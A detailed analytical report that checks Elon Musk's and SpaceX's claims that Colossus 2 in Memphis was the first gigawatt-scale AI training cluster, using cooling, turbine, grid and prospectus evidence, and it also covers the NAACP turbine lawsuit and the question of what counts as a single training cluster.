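On 14 April 2026 the NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court in Mississippi. The main dispute is whether a turbine on a trailer is a mobile source of pollution, which would be exempt, or a stationary one, which needs a permit before construction. xAI relied on the state's letter. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the exemption is for much smaller generators and that federal law can treat a turbine as stationary even when mounted on a vehicle. They also pointed out that each machine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

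Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* announced the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the unpermitted pollution before trial. The company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines. On 15 June the US Department of Justice asked to join the case and have it dismissed, partly on national security grounds, because the military uses Grok. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown let the government join but rejected its claim that it could end the suit by itself.

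On 30 October, Brown refused the company's own request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines were not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts, and that the regulator's letter did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling did not decide whether xAI had broken the law (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*). The company had also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case.

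The effect on capacity depends on what the court orders. The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which would raise the cost of the electricity without reducing the supply. An order to install better pollution controls could take turbines out of service during installation. An injunction against running the turbines would remove most of the site's power unless the permanent plant or a grid connection was ready. SpaceX warned investors that injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business.

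None of these outcomes would change the January figure, since a turbine produces the same electricity with or without a permit, but they affect how much of the later capacity SpaceX can depend on.

### Power from the grid

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, supplies the region's electricity, and MLGW distributes it in Memphis. In 2025 MLGW discussed a supply of between 260 MW and 1.1 GW for Colossus 2, but xAI never submitted a final request.

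TVA's board gave the first reported approval on 20 August 2026, when it accepted a request from MZX Tech for more than 100 MW. The board did not disclose the full amount. Measured AI explains that TVA needs a board vote for any firm supply above 100 MW, so the published figure may be just the threshold for a vote. TVA spokesman Dan Pratt told the Memphis Commercial Appeal that MZX Tech would buy directly from TVA and that SpaceX would build the transmission lines and transformers. The timing therefore depends heavily on SpaceX's construction.

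Musk gave a much larger number on 29 November, when he wrote that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA "at half a megavolt" (500 kilovolts) and that the link "will provide almost a gigawatt of additional power". Voltgrid News found no statement from TVA or MLGW confirming the voltage, capacity or start date. Reports of the connection followed in early December, more than ten months after the January post.

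SemiAnalysis projected a shortfall of 300 MW. Musk's figure of almost a gigawatt of firm power would cover that three times over, but TVA's figure of 100 MW would leave about 200 MW to find, assuming SemiAnalysis had not already counted those 100 MW.

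## Cooling, chips and IT power at Colossus 2

When Musk announced the first gigawatt training cluster on 17 January 2026, Colossus 2 was probably running about 110,000 chips on 239 MW of IT power. Its cooling equipment could have supported somewhat more chips, but far too few to use a gigawatt. Servers for the full batch of 550,000 chips that Musk had promised in July 2025 would need about a gigawatt. The site reached that size sometime between June and October 2026.

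### The first six months

xAI built the first part of Colossus 2 unusually fast. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues credited the company with taking the site from nothing to 200 MW in six months. By their count, OpenAI and its partners Oracle and Crusoe had needed 15 months for the same amount. xAI had a head start because it bought an existing warehouse, along with two neighbouring plots totalling 100 acres.

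The 200 MW was cooling capacity, and the chips came later. One of Musk's posts showed that xAI had installed some server racks by July, but the analysts warned that a data centre's GPUs start working some time after the building is ready. They expected xAI to be training large models there in early 2026 if it could raise the money.

In September 2025 xAI had no obvious place to put a gigawatt of computers. The analysts thought it could add a second storey inside the 40-foot-high warehouse, put up a smaller building on one of its plots, buy more land (perhaps in Mississippi), or fit everything into the existing space with an unusual layout. That December xAI chose a version of buying more land when it bought a building in Southaven, Mississippi.

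Money was another constraint. Nvidia had allocated the chips to xAI, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, but xAI still had to find tens of billions of dollars to pay for them and the rest of the site. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had cost $9.1 billion by the time the first 110,000 chips were running. At the same cost per chip, a site with 550,000 chips would have cost about $45 billion. xAI raised $20 billion in the funding round it announced eleven days before Musk's post.

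In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, SpaceX told investors that it brought the first cluster online in 91 days, and compared this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data centre on an empty site. The 91 days cannot run from the purchase of the warehouse, which was 226 days before the October image that Epoch AI uses to date the first cluster. Counting back 91 days from that image gives 20 July, so SpaceX may have started counting when the first racks went in. The two-year benchmark also includes constructing the building, so the comparison favours SpaceX.

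### Epoch AI's reply to Musk

On 19 January, two days after Musk's post, Epoch AI wrote on X that Colossus 2 was running but would probably not reach one gigawatt until May. Epoch said the site had too little cooling to run 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. The Blackwell generation includes the GB200 and GB300. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a copy of the Tom's Hardware article, put the site's cooling capacity at 350 MW.

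The cooling equipment releases heat to the outside air and can release more when that air is cold, so January is close to the best case for a site in Memphis. If the equipment could not cool 550,000 chips in January, it would fall even further short in July.

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt in February 2026, but in its January post it moved that date back by three months. Epoch AI dates a site's first gigawatt by facility power, which is an easier test than IT power, and it judged that Colossus 2 still had not met that test.

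Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have answered Epoch AI in public. The article included an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot, in line with the suggestion that xAI might be launching the site in phases. That answer was not a company statement, although SpaceX later described a phased launch to investors.

### How many chips make a gigawatt

Musk gave no chip count in his January post. Epoch AI tested the claim using a figure of 550,000 chips because Musk had announced that number for the site's first batch. A separate Epoch AI dataset lists 550,000 as a planned total, with an unknown split between GB200s and GB300s. SpaceX's June filing lets readers work out how much power that many chips would need, since it gives the size of two working clusters and of an expansion that was not yet fully operational.

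| Part of Colossus 2 | Processors | "Compute power" | Power per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | about 110,000 GB200 | about 210 MW | 1.91 kW |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 2.00 kW |
| Next phase | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 MW | about 1.8 kW |
| All three | at least 440,000 | over 830 MW | about 1.9 kW |

Power per processor is the third column divided by the second. The result for the next phase is less reliable because SpaceX gave only minimums. If those GB300s need 2 kW each, as in the second cluster, 220,000 of them would use 440 MW.

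Applying the first cluster's figure to the planned batch gives

550,000 processors × 1.91 kW = 1,050 MW

Based on SpaceX's figures, Epoch AI interprets this as GPU server power, equivalent to about 1,200 MW of IT power and 1,680 MW of facility power. A site with all 550,000 chips would therefore have reached a gigawatt by any of these measures. Musk may have been describing the full planned cluster when only the first part had been switched on.

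Musk appears to have been counting single GPUs, because their servers would need about one gigawatt, while servers for the same number of two-GPU modules would need about 2.1 GW. SpaceX seems to count the same way, since 1.9 kW is plausible for one GPU and its share of the server but too low for two.

The 110,000 processors in the first cluster at Colossus 2 were a fifth of the planned batch. The cluster's GPU server power was 21% of the gigawatt Musk claimed, its IT power was 24%, and its facility power was 34%.

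### Why 350 MW of cooling fits 239 MW of IT power

In January, Epoch AI put Colossus 2's cooling capacity at 350 MW in its dispute with Musk, but its timeline for the site gives only 239 MW of IT power on 13 January. The figures differ because the first covers all the cooling equipment installed by then, while the second covers only the computing hardware that Epoch AI believed was in service. A growing site usually has spare cooling capacity because builders have to install cooling before they can run the chips that need it.

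The images show that xAI added an array of large fans beside the main building between October and 13 January. Epoch AI identified the fans as dry-cooling condensers and judged the array to be almost complete. Two similar arrays appeared to be under construction, and xAI had also installed more chillers, batteries and gas turbines. Epoch AI still kept its October estimate of IT power because it did not believe the second cluster was running yet.

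The first cluster used at least 239 MW of the cooling. That left at most 111 MW for new chips, less than half of the 251 MW that the second cluster later added.

### The most that could have run in January

Even if Epoch AI was wrong to assume that only the first cluster was running, the cooling equipment limited how many chips xAI could have used. Each GB200 needs about 1.91 × 1.14, or 2.18 kW, of IT power. If every megawatt of cooling had gone to computing hardware,

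350 MW ÷ 2.18 kW = about 161,000 processors

The electricity supply gives a similar limit. The highest estimate of turbine capacity in mid-January was 566 MW. At a PUE of 1.4, that could have supported 404 MW of IT power, or about 186,000 processors, if every turbine was running. Both limits are about a third of the planned 550,000 processors, though one is based on fans in satellite images and the other on turbine ratings.

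Errors in the cooling estimate are unlikely to change the conclusion. The full batch of chips would have produced about 1,200 MW of heat, 3.4 times the estimated cooling capacity. Epoch AI thinks the actual capacity could be at most about twice the estimate. Even then, the site could have run only about 322,000 chips at full power, and the turbines could not have supplied enough electricity for that many. Mobile cooling units might add some capacity that the formula misses, but they would also need electricity.

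A better objection is that chips do not have to run at full power. If xAI had connected 550,000 of them to 350 MW of cooling, each could have used about 640 watts of IT power, 29% of its full requirement. Epoch AI's cooling estimate therefore cannot rule out a building full of idle or slowed-down chips. But nobody has produced evidence that 550,000 chips were there, and SpaceX itself describes the chips as arriving in groups of 110,000 or more.

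SpaceX's account leaves some doubt about when the second cluster came online. The company told investors that, "following the initial cluster", it brought the second one online in 64 days. If those days began when the first cluster was finished in October, the second would have been running by about 22 December, almost four weeks before Musk's post. The two clusters together would then have had 430 MW of GPU server power, 490 MW of IT power and about 686 MW of facility power.

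Even that interpretation, the most favourable to Musk, puts the site more than 300 MW short of a gigawatt. It is also hard to reconcile with the images, because the new cooling array was unfinished on 13 January and two full clusters would have needed more power than the turbines could produce. The 64 days more likely began later. If SpaceX finished the second cluster around the time of the 6 April image, they would have begun in early February.

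### From 239 MW to 1,246 MW

Colossus 2 grew about fivefold in the year after the first cluster started. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates by the date of the evidence. Facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.4, except in the last row, where it is Epoch AI's own total.

| Date of evidence | IT power | Facility power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 239 MW | 335 MW | 278,000 H100e |
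| 13 January 2026 | 239 MW | 335 MW | 278,000 H100e |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 MW | 686 MW | 556,000 H100e |
| 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW | 1,112,000 H100e |
| 28 October 2026 | 1,246 MW | about 1,680 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |

By 6 April the dry-cooling array that had been nearly complete in January was working. A second array to its south, with larger fans, was about half finished, and SpaceX had added more chillers. Work was starting on an array for the second building. Epoch AI concluded that the second cluster of 110,000 processors was running. It reached its 490 MW estimate by adding 14% for other equipment to SpaceX's total of 430 MW for the two clusters, and found the visible cooling consistent with that estimate.

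The June estimate is less certain. Epoch AI reached 946 MW by adding SpaceX's "over 400" megawatts for the next phase to the 430 MW already running, then adding the same 14%. On 1 June, SpaceX said it expected to complete that phase. Epoch AI judged from images taken later that month that the expansion was finished on time, but its two physical checks gave lower results. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the power plant about 900 MW.

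These differences are well within Epoch AI's usual margin of error, and they do not affect whether the site had passed a gigawatt of facility power, since even 850 MW of IT power corresponds to 1,190 MW for the whole facility. They do affect whether IT power alone had reached a gigawatt, because the estimate was so close to that level. If the new GB300s each needed 2 kW, IT power would have been about 992 MW once all of them were installed, but the site did not seem to have enough cooling for that.

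The next increase came with the third building, which had only half a roof in mid-June. In August, Epoch AI expected it to be finished in late February 2027, when the site would reach 1,531 MW of IT power. SpaceX moved faster. According to *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (Winer, 2026), Epoch AI counted three buildings as operational in an image from 28 October and raised its estimate to 1,246 MW. The extra 300 MW was about half of what Epoch AI had expected the completed building and its cooling to add.

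Epoch AI published the new figure several weeks after the image. On 6 November it still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, the June estimate, behind Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Late that month it raised the figure to 1,246 MW, which put Colossus 2 in first place. The equipment behind the 300 MW increase was already there in October, so SpaceX did not add that capacity in November.

The October estimate implies roughly as many chips as Musk had promised for the first batch. Removing the 14% allowance leaves about 1,093 MW of GPU server power, enough for 546,000 processors at 2 kW each or 572,000 at 1.91 kW. This check is rough because Epoch AI may have estimated the newest equipment's power from its cooling rather than from a chip count. The result agrees with Epoch AI's November 2025 forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e.

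The site may not have had enough power to run everything at once in October. At full load it would have needed about 1,680 MW, while the 69 turbines in place at the end of July had a capacity of very roughly 1,520 MW. Data centres typically average 60–80% of full load, which would have been between about 1,010 and 1,340 MW, and those turbines could have supplied that.

### One gigawatt in May, 1.5 GW in April

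Epoch AI's January forecast held up well. Estimated facility power was about 686 MW on 6 April and 1,324 MW on 15 June, so it passed a gigawatt between those dates. Linear interpolation puts the crossing around 10 May. The exact day is uncertain because new capacity arrives in large blocks, but May is in the middle of the possible range. IT power reached a gigawatt later, most likely between mid-June and late October.

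Colossus 2 did not reach the 1.5 GW that Musk had promised for April by any measure. Early that month, its IT power was 490 MW, a third of the promised amount, and its facility power was less than half of that amount. There is no estimate for the end of April, but SpaceX was adding equipment throughout the spring, so the site is unlikely to have been larger then than in mid-June, when both estimates were still below 1.5 GW. The June facility estimate was only about 12% short, a gap that errors in the method could explain. However, SpaceX had not finished its third phase by the time of its 1 June filing, so a large underestimate for April is unlikely. The electricity supply was also too small, at about 1.3 GW in mid-May.

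Facility power passed 1.5 GW between 15 June and 28 October, so the upgrade was between six weeks and six months late. If Musk meant IT power, Colossus 2 had still not reached 1.5 GW by the end of October.

### The forecast of December 2026

On 6 December Musk made another prediction, in reply to a post that cited Epoch AI's estimate of 1,246 MW and called Colossus 2 the largest AI data centre in the world. He wrote that the site "will be ~double that number within ~30 days". TMTPost and Winer both calculated that this meant about 2.5 GW of IT power by early January 2027. Musk did not give a figure in gigawatts or name the buildings that would provide the increase.

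He may have been counting two more sites in Southaven. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reported on 3 November that Musk had announced the sites, called Gun Range and Spam, as additions to Colossus 2 by the end of the year. Epoch AI would probably count them too, because it treats buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, whether or not a network connects them.

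Epoch AI expects much slower growth. According to Winer, it projects 1,776 MW for the first quarter of 2027, about 700 MW less than Musk's forecast. Its August projection for the same quarter was lower, at 1,531 MW.

The doubling would require SpaceX to build far faster than it has so far. The 1,246 MW estimate is for 28 October, so SpaceX would have had 69 days, not 30, to add the same amount again. That would still mean adding about 18 MW of IT power a day. The site added about 6.5 MW a day in its fastest measured period, from April to June 2026, and an average of just over 2 MW a day from June to October.

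Cooling and electricity would have to grow at the same rate. The cooling equipment that Epoch AI foresaw in August would bring the site to about 1,390 MW, or enough for 1.5 GW of IT power with mobile coolers. A doubled site would need almost 3.4 GW at full load, based on the ratio of facility power to IT power in Epoch AI's October estimates, about 1.35. The July turbine fleet and the grid connection that Musk described in November would together provide about 2.5 GW.

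That might cover average demand, which would be 2.0 to 2.7 GW at typical levels of use, but only if the connection were working by early January. TVA has given no date for the connection.

SpaceX has beaten an outside forecast before. It had the third building in use about four months earlier than Epoch AI expected. But both power figures in Musk's January post were premature, and by the time of his December forecast nobody had published an estimate above 1,246 MW for the site's IT power.

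## What SpaceX's filings claim and whether Colossus 2 is one training cluster

In 2026 SpaceX restated the claim from Musk's January post to investors, calling itself "the first company to deploy a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". It had drafted that sentence by 30 March, when it put the compute power of the two Memphis sites combined at 0.7 GW. The March version is true only if SpaceX counts the facility power of both sites as one cluster, or counts equipment it had designed but not yet installed. It is harder to judge whether the buildings form a single cluster, because they are close enough together to share a training run, but SpaceX does not give the speed of the links between them in its descriptions of the cluster.

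### From a post to a prospectus

SpaceX made the statement to sell shares. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), the company filed its first public prospectus on 20 May. It amended the document on 1 June and went public on 12 June. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so SpaceX took a greater legal risk with this sentence than Musk did with his post. Even so, the statement may not have been checked. The cover carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, has not approved the shares or vouched for the document's accuracy. SpaceX also says its statements about market position rest partly on management's estimates and are "inherently uncertain and imprecise".

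SpaceX's wording differs slightly from Musk's and is easier to defend. Musk called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt cluster and said it was operational. SpaceX says it was the first company to "deploy" one, and a company can be deploying a cluster for months before the last chips are running. SpaceX makes that claim without a "we believe", but it is inconsistent about size. In one passage it claims only to own "what we believe to be" the largest AI training clusters on Earth, while in its list of company milestones it claims the "largest coherent supercomputer" without that qualifier.

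SpaceX's milestone list dates the achievement only to 2026. The same entry was already in the draft of 30 March, so SpaceX must have meant some time in the first three months of the year. Musk's post falls in that period.

### What "gigawatt-scale" admits

SpaceX's glossary applies "gigawatt-scale" to any equipment or site "designed to generate, transmit, or consume approximately one gigawatt or more". This definition is broad enough to include a site that is designed for slightly less than a gigawatt, has not yet reached its designed capacity, or only generates or transmits the power.

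"Designed to" is the most generous part of the definition, because a campus planned for a gigawatt meets it while most of the site is still being built. Under this reading, Colossus 2 could have been gigawatt-scale in October 2025, when its first chips started running and the facility had about a third of a gigawatt of power. But every rival with a gigawatt design could claim the same from the day its own first chips ran, so the first to switch on would win even if a rival reached a gigawatt sooner.

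The definition covers generating, transmitting or consuming a gigawatt, so SpaceX can choose where to measure. A power station that generates a gigawatt qualifies, as does a substation that transmits one, even if the computers they serve use far less. Only "consume" describes what a data centre does, and the definition does not specify whether it applies to the whole facility, the computing hardware or the servers. Because the definition refers to "capacity", SpaceX does not have to show actual use. "Approximately" has no stated margin, so a reader cannot tell whether 900 MW would be enough.

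SpaceX also calls other equipment "gigawatt-scale". In its March draft, *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX wrote that the Memphis building of Colossus 2 could run entirely on its own "gigawatt-scale natural gas power plant". Turbine counts suggest the plant reached its first gigawatt between early February and mid-May, so it may not have had a gigawatt of generators when SpaceX wrote this. The company also claims the first "gigawatt-scale" installation of Megapacks, batteries that can deliver that much power for only about two hours.

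### How the text changed between March and June

SpaceX sent the SEC two confidential drafts before publishing the prospectus. The claim to be first stayed the same apart from a comma, but the definitions around it changed.

| | Draft of 30 March | Draft of 7 May | Public text of 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the newer site | Macrohard (Memphis) and Macrohardrr (Southaven) | Colossus II | Colossus II |
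| Definition of "gigawatt-scale" | None | "Designed to" | "Designed to" |
| Is Colossus 1 part of the cluster? | Yes | Not described as part | Not described as part |

The March glossary defined "terawatt-scale", a term for plans a thousand times larger, but not "gigawatt-scale". SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 2 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added a definition of "gigawatt-scale" that copies the older entry almost word for word, with the smaller unit. SpaceX therefore made the claim before it defined the term. An investor reading the March text would reasonably have taken "gigawatt-scale" to mean a cluster that used about a gigawatt.

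The SEC may have asked for the definition. *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026), a study of the SEC's letters to SpaceX, reports that the first letter went out on 24 April with 56 comments, against a recent average of 22. The definition appeared less than two weeks later, in the draft of 7 May. However, the revisions that Usvyatsky and McKenna say they matched to the letters concern user numbers, risk factors, shareholders' rights, the useful lives of equipment and tax. The timing alone does not show that the SEC questioned the gigawatt claim.

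SpaceX also stopped describing Colossus 1 as part of the cluster. In March it described the site as "forming part of our coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", but by 7 May the entry gave only the address. A likely reason is that Anthropic agreed in May to take all of Colossus 1's capacity, and SpaceX could hardly use the site for its own training runs after leasing it to a competitor. SpaceX still describes the Colossus 2 buildings as "part of" the cluster but doesn't say what the rest of it is.

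SpaceX narrowed other claims during the same weeks. In March it called itself the first "to successfully dock a private spacecraft" with the International Space Station, and by June it called itself the first private company to do so. It also changed its description of the Falcon 9 from the first reusable rocket of its class to the first "rapidly reusable" one. Someone was evidently reviewing the uses of "first", but SpaceX did not add a similar qualification to the cluster claim.

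The company also removed a cost figure. The March draft put construction of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, against an industry benchmark of $12.3 million. The June text says only that costs were "considerably lower" than benchmarks. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* noted the deletion and calculated that SpaceX could recover its infrastructure spending in under a month. At 430 MW, the March figure comes to about $1.2 billion, slightly less than one month's payment from Anthropic. But that excludes the data centre's chips, which make up most of the total cost.

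### Where the 1.0 GW comes from

One figure in the public text seems to support the claim directly. SpaceX says that Colossus and Colossus II "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power", with further capacity for running the data centres. In March, the figure in the equivalent sentence was 0.7 GW.

Neither sentence is dated. Many operating figures in the June document are for 31 March, but this one cannot be, because SpaceX had put the total at 0.7 GW the day before. Under the prospectus's general terms, its contents are accurate as of its own date, so the natural reading is that the figure applies to 1 June.

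Both totals can be checked against the disclosed clusters. The table treats SpaceX's figures for Colossus 2 as GPU server power and converts them to IT and facility power using Epoch AI's ratio of 1.14 and a PUE of 1.4. For Colossus 1, it starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW of IT power and uses the same factors to calculate server and facility power.

| | GPU server power | IT power | Facility power |
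|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 298 MW | 340 MW | 476 MW |
| Colossus 2, first two clusters | 430 MW | 490 MW | 686 MW |
| Both sites without the expansion | 728 MW | 830 MW | 1,162 MW |
| Expansion under way in June | over 400 MW | over 456 MW | over 638 MW |
| Both sites with the expansion | over 1,128 MW | over 1,286 MW | over 1,800 MW |

The March figure closely matches the first column, GPU server power. Without the expansion, the two sites come to 728 MW by that measure, which rounds to 0.7 GW. Their IT power would round to 0.8 GW and their facility power to 1.2 GW. This supports Epoch AI's reading of "compute power" and suggests that the second cluster at Colossus 2 was running by 30 March, a week before the satellite image that Epoch AI uses to date it.

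The June figure can be right only if part of the expansion was already running. The completed clusters fall 272 MW short of 1,000 MW, so about two-thirds of the "over 400" megawatts would have to be in service. That is plausible, because interpolating between Epoch AI's estimates for April and mid-June gives Colossus 2 about 750 MW of server power on 1 June, or roughly 1,050 MW with Colossus 1. SpaceX's total was therefore probably fair at the time, but the site had grown a great deal since the company first claimed the record.

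A larger problem is that the total includes Colossus 1, which the June glossary no longer places in the cluster. Without it, the cluster is a single site with about 0.7 GW of compute power. The two-site total is the only figure near a gigawatt in SpaceX's summary, so the summary gives no such figure for the cluster alone.

SpaceX's March claim would be true if Colossus 1 and 2 counted as one cluster, as they did in that draft, because their combined facility power was about 1,160 MW. The pair would have passed a gigawatt once Colossus 2 had about 374 MW of IT power, which happened between 13 January and 30 March. On 17 January the pair probably had about 810 MW of facility power. They could have had a gigawatt that day only if the second cluster was already running, and the unfinished cooling equipment and limited turbine capacity make that less likely.

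Colossus 2 alone had probably passed a gigawatt of facility power by the time the prospectus became public, so SpaceX could exclude Colossus 1 from the cluster and still call the rest gigawatt-scale. But the milestone would then date from about May rather than the first quarter, giving rivals more time to have reached it first.

### What a single training run requires

"Coherent" has no glossary entry either. SpaceX uses the word more loosely than engineers who use it for chips that can all work on one training run. In its summary, SpaceX says that "cluster-level coherence through tight integration across software and hardware systems" makes training and inference more efficient. In the March draft, it also planned to join satellites into a "massive, coherent constellation of compute". Lasers between satellites could hardly match the connections inside a data centre, so SpaceX seems to use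 the word for equipment that operates as one system, whatever the speed of its links.

One step of training shows what the stricter meaning requires. Developers usually split the chips into groups, each with a complete copy of the model. Each group processes different text and calculates how to change each of the model's internal numbers, called parameters. The groups then average their results, update their copies and begin the next step. This method is called data parallelism. Within a group, the chips divide up the model and have to exchange partial results many times during each step.

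The exchanges inside a group need the fastest connections, so developers keep most of that traffic within a rack or a small part of a building. Groups in different buildings need to exchange only their averages, once per step. If each building first combines its own results, the speed it needs is

link speed = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ time allowed

SpaceX expects its next models to have "multiple trillions of parameters". For a model with two trillion parameters at 16 bits each, a building would have to send 32 trillion bits. Doing so in one second would require a link of 32 terabits per second in each direction, or 40 optical channels of 800 gigabits per second each. An ordinary cable could carry this, since it contains many fibres and each fibre can carry dozens of channels. Over a short distance, the obstacle is the cost of the networking equipment.

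Delay matters less than bandwidth for this kind of exchange. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre in glass fibre, so a signal could cross the road between the Colossus 2 buildings in a few microseconds. Colossus 1 is about 13 kilometres away in a straight line, which would take 65 microseconds. A training step lasts several seconds, so neither delay would slow it noticeably, though both would seriously slow the constant exchanges inside a group.

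Synchronisation is harder when the chips differ, because every group has to finish a step before any can start the next, so the slowest group determines the speed. Colossus 1 has mostly H100 and H200 chips. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 processor at Colossus 2 has about 2.5 times the peak performance of an H100. A run across both sites would leave the newer chips idle for part of each step unless engineers gave the older ones less work. Balancing work within Colossus 2 is much easier because its GB200s and GB300s are similar.

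Failures become more frequent as a training run uses more chips. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or one about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on the 220,000 processors of Colossus 2's first two clusters would be interrupted about every 14 minutes. A run of that size would spend much of its time recovering unless it could continue without the broken machines or restart very quickly from a saved copy.

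Developers can also relax these conditions. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging results, which greatly reduces the traffic between them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is even easier to divide, because one site can generate the attempts while another updates the model. These methods let developers train one model across loosely connected sites, so a single training run does not necessarily require a single cluster.

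### What is known about the links in Memphis

SpaceX's filings show where the buildings are much more clearly than how they are connected. The March draft gives three addresses: Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis for Colossus 1, Tulane Road in Memphis for the main Colossus 2 building, and Stateline Road in Southaven for the third building. It describes them together as "a cluster of high-density data centers" along the state border. Here "cluster" could simply mean that the buildings are near one another.

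The draft cites "high-speed networking" and "efficient networking" as reasons for the sites' speed and low cost. It does not give the capacity of any link between the buildings, describe a fibre route to Colossus 1, or name a training run that used more than one site. The shared power plant in Southaven is not evidence of a data link, since two buildings can draw on the same generators without exchanging data.

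The case that Colossus 2 is one training cluster therefore rests mainly on plausibility. Its buildings are next to each other, all the disclosed clusters use the same generation of Nvidia chips, and the engineering needed to connect them is well within what other companies have described. It would be surprising if SpaceX had bought hundreds of thousands of chips for training and left each building isolated. The argument is weaker for Colossus 1, because it is farther away and has older chips, and because Anthropic now uses it.

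In January, probably only the first 110,000 processors were running, and SpaceX describes them as a single cluster, so there was little reason to ask whether Colossus 2 was one cluster. Those processors may well have been coherent, but they had about 335 MW of facility power, well short of a gigawatt. The parts that would take Colossus 2 past a gigawatt came later, as did the need to connect several buildings.

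### Applying the standard to Google and Microsoft

Google has published better evidence of training across sites than SpaceX has. In its December 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google said it had trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, on chips in several data centres. It split the model across the chips in each pod, a unit of up to 4,096 chips, and used data parallelism between pods. Training was synchronous, so all the pods completed each step together. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes the same approach with newer pods of 8,960 chips.

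Microsoft made a similar claim in November 2025, when it announced that a dedicated fibre network connected its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, roughly 1,100 kilometres apart, so that they could work together on large training jobs. Light needs at least 5.5 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, about 85 times as long as between Colossus 1 and 2. Microsoft presented the network as a way around the limits on power and space at any one location. Unlike Google, which described a model it had already trained, Microsoft described only the network's purpose.

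If sites that can share a training run count as one cluster, SpaceX can count Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. But the comparison must then also include the combined totals for Google's data centres and for Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites. Epoch AI's ranking does not provide these combined totals, because it generally treats buildings more than 10 kilometres apart as separate sites. A company with several medium-sized campuses could therefore have passed a gigawatt in total without appearing near the top of the list.

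A rule that limits a cluster to one campus fits SpaceX's present description better. That rule excludes Colossus 1 and rivals' distant sites, so Colossus 2 has to reach a gigawatt by itself, which it had not done in January or March. SpaceX cannot fairly use the broader rule to date its achievement and the narrower one to exclude competitors.

A still stricter test would require proof of a training run. Google's account would show that its sites had worked together, but not that they had used a gigawatt. SpaceX would need to report a run on most of the chips at Colossus 2. That may be too much to ask of any company, because developers rarely use an entire site for one job and no other gigawatt claim has had to meet this test.

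### Who used the chips

SpaceX certainly used Colossus 2 for training. In the March draft, it said the Memphis building was "currently powering training for our next frontier models, including Grok-5". The plural "models" suggests that several runs shared the hardware, in which case no single model had all of it. SpaceX also said it designed the Southaven building to train Grok 5. That building had only half a roof in mid-June, so it cannot have been used for training in the first half of the year.

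At that point SpaceX wrote that it "may explore monetizing excess capacity" and might compete with companies that rent out computing power, such as CoreWeave and Nebius. Within two months it had a contract with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Morningstar, or $15 billion a year, according to The Decoder. One month's payment exceeds the $818 million in revenue that SpaceX's whole AI business earned in the first quarter of 2026.

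The Anthropic deal appears to extend to Colossus 2. According to a passage from the prospectus quoted in *SpaceX S-1*, an online forum discussion, the agreements cover both sites and run until May 2029. A forum post is a weak source, but Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 2. At $1.25 billion a month for three years, the total would be about $45 billion. SpaceX has also supplied computing capacity to Cursor and made agreements with Google and Reflection, an AI model start-up.

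These customers do not disqualify Colossus 2 under SpaceX's definition, which covers running models as well as training them. They matter under the stricter definition because chips that Anthropic is using are not available for a Grok training run, even if the network would allow it. Several companies can share a well-connected site, and SpaceX could in principle use all the chips together again when the leases end. Until then, its largest possible training run is smaller than the site's total capacity, which was at or just above a gigawatt of facility power when the leasing began. Colossus 2 may therefore have reached a gigawatt at about the time it stopped being fully available to one developer.

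### Capacity, average use and useful computing

The totals so far are capacities, and a site normally draws less. Epoch AI considers an average draw of 60–80% of capacity typical, which would put Colossus 2 at only about 200 to 270 MW in January. At those rates, a site needs between 1.25 and 1.67 GW of facility power capacity to average a gigawatt. Colossus 2's estimated 1,324 MW in mid-June would be enough only near the top of the 60–80% range, while the 1,680 MW in late October would be enough at any point in it. By this measure, the site probably started averaging a gigawatt in the second half of 2026.

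The range comes from data centres in general, and Colossus 2's average could be higher or lower depending on how SpaceX uses it. A long training run keeps chips busy day and night, so a site devoted to training might exceed 80%. Inference depends on when people use the models, so it tends to fall at night. New clusters also spend weeks in testing, which would lower the average at a site expanding as quickly as this one.

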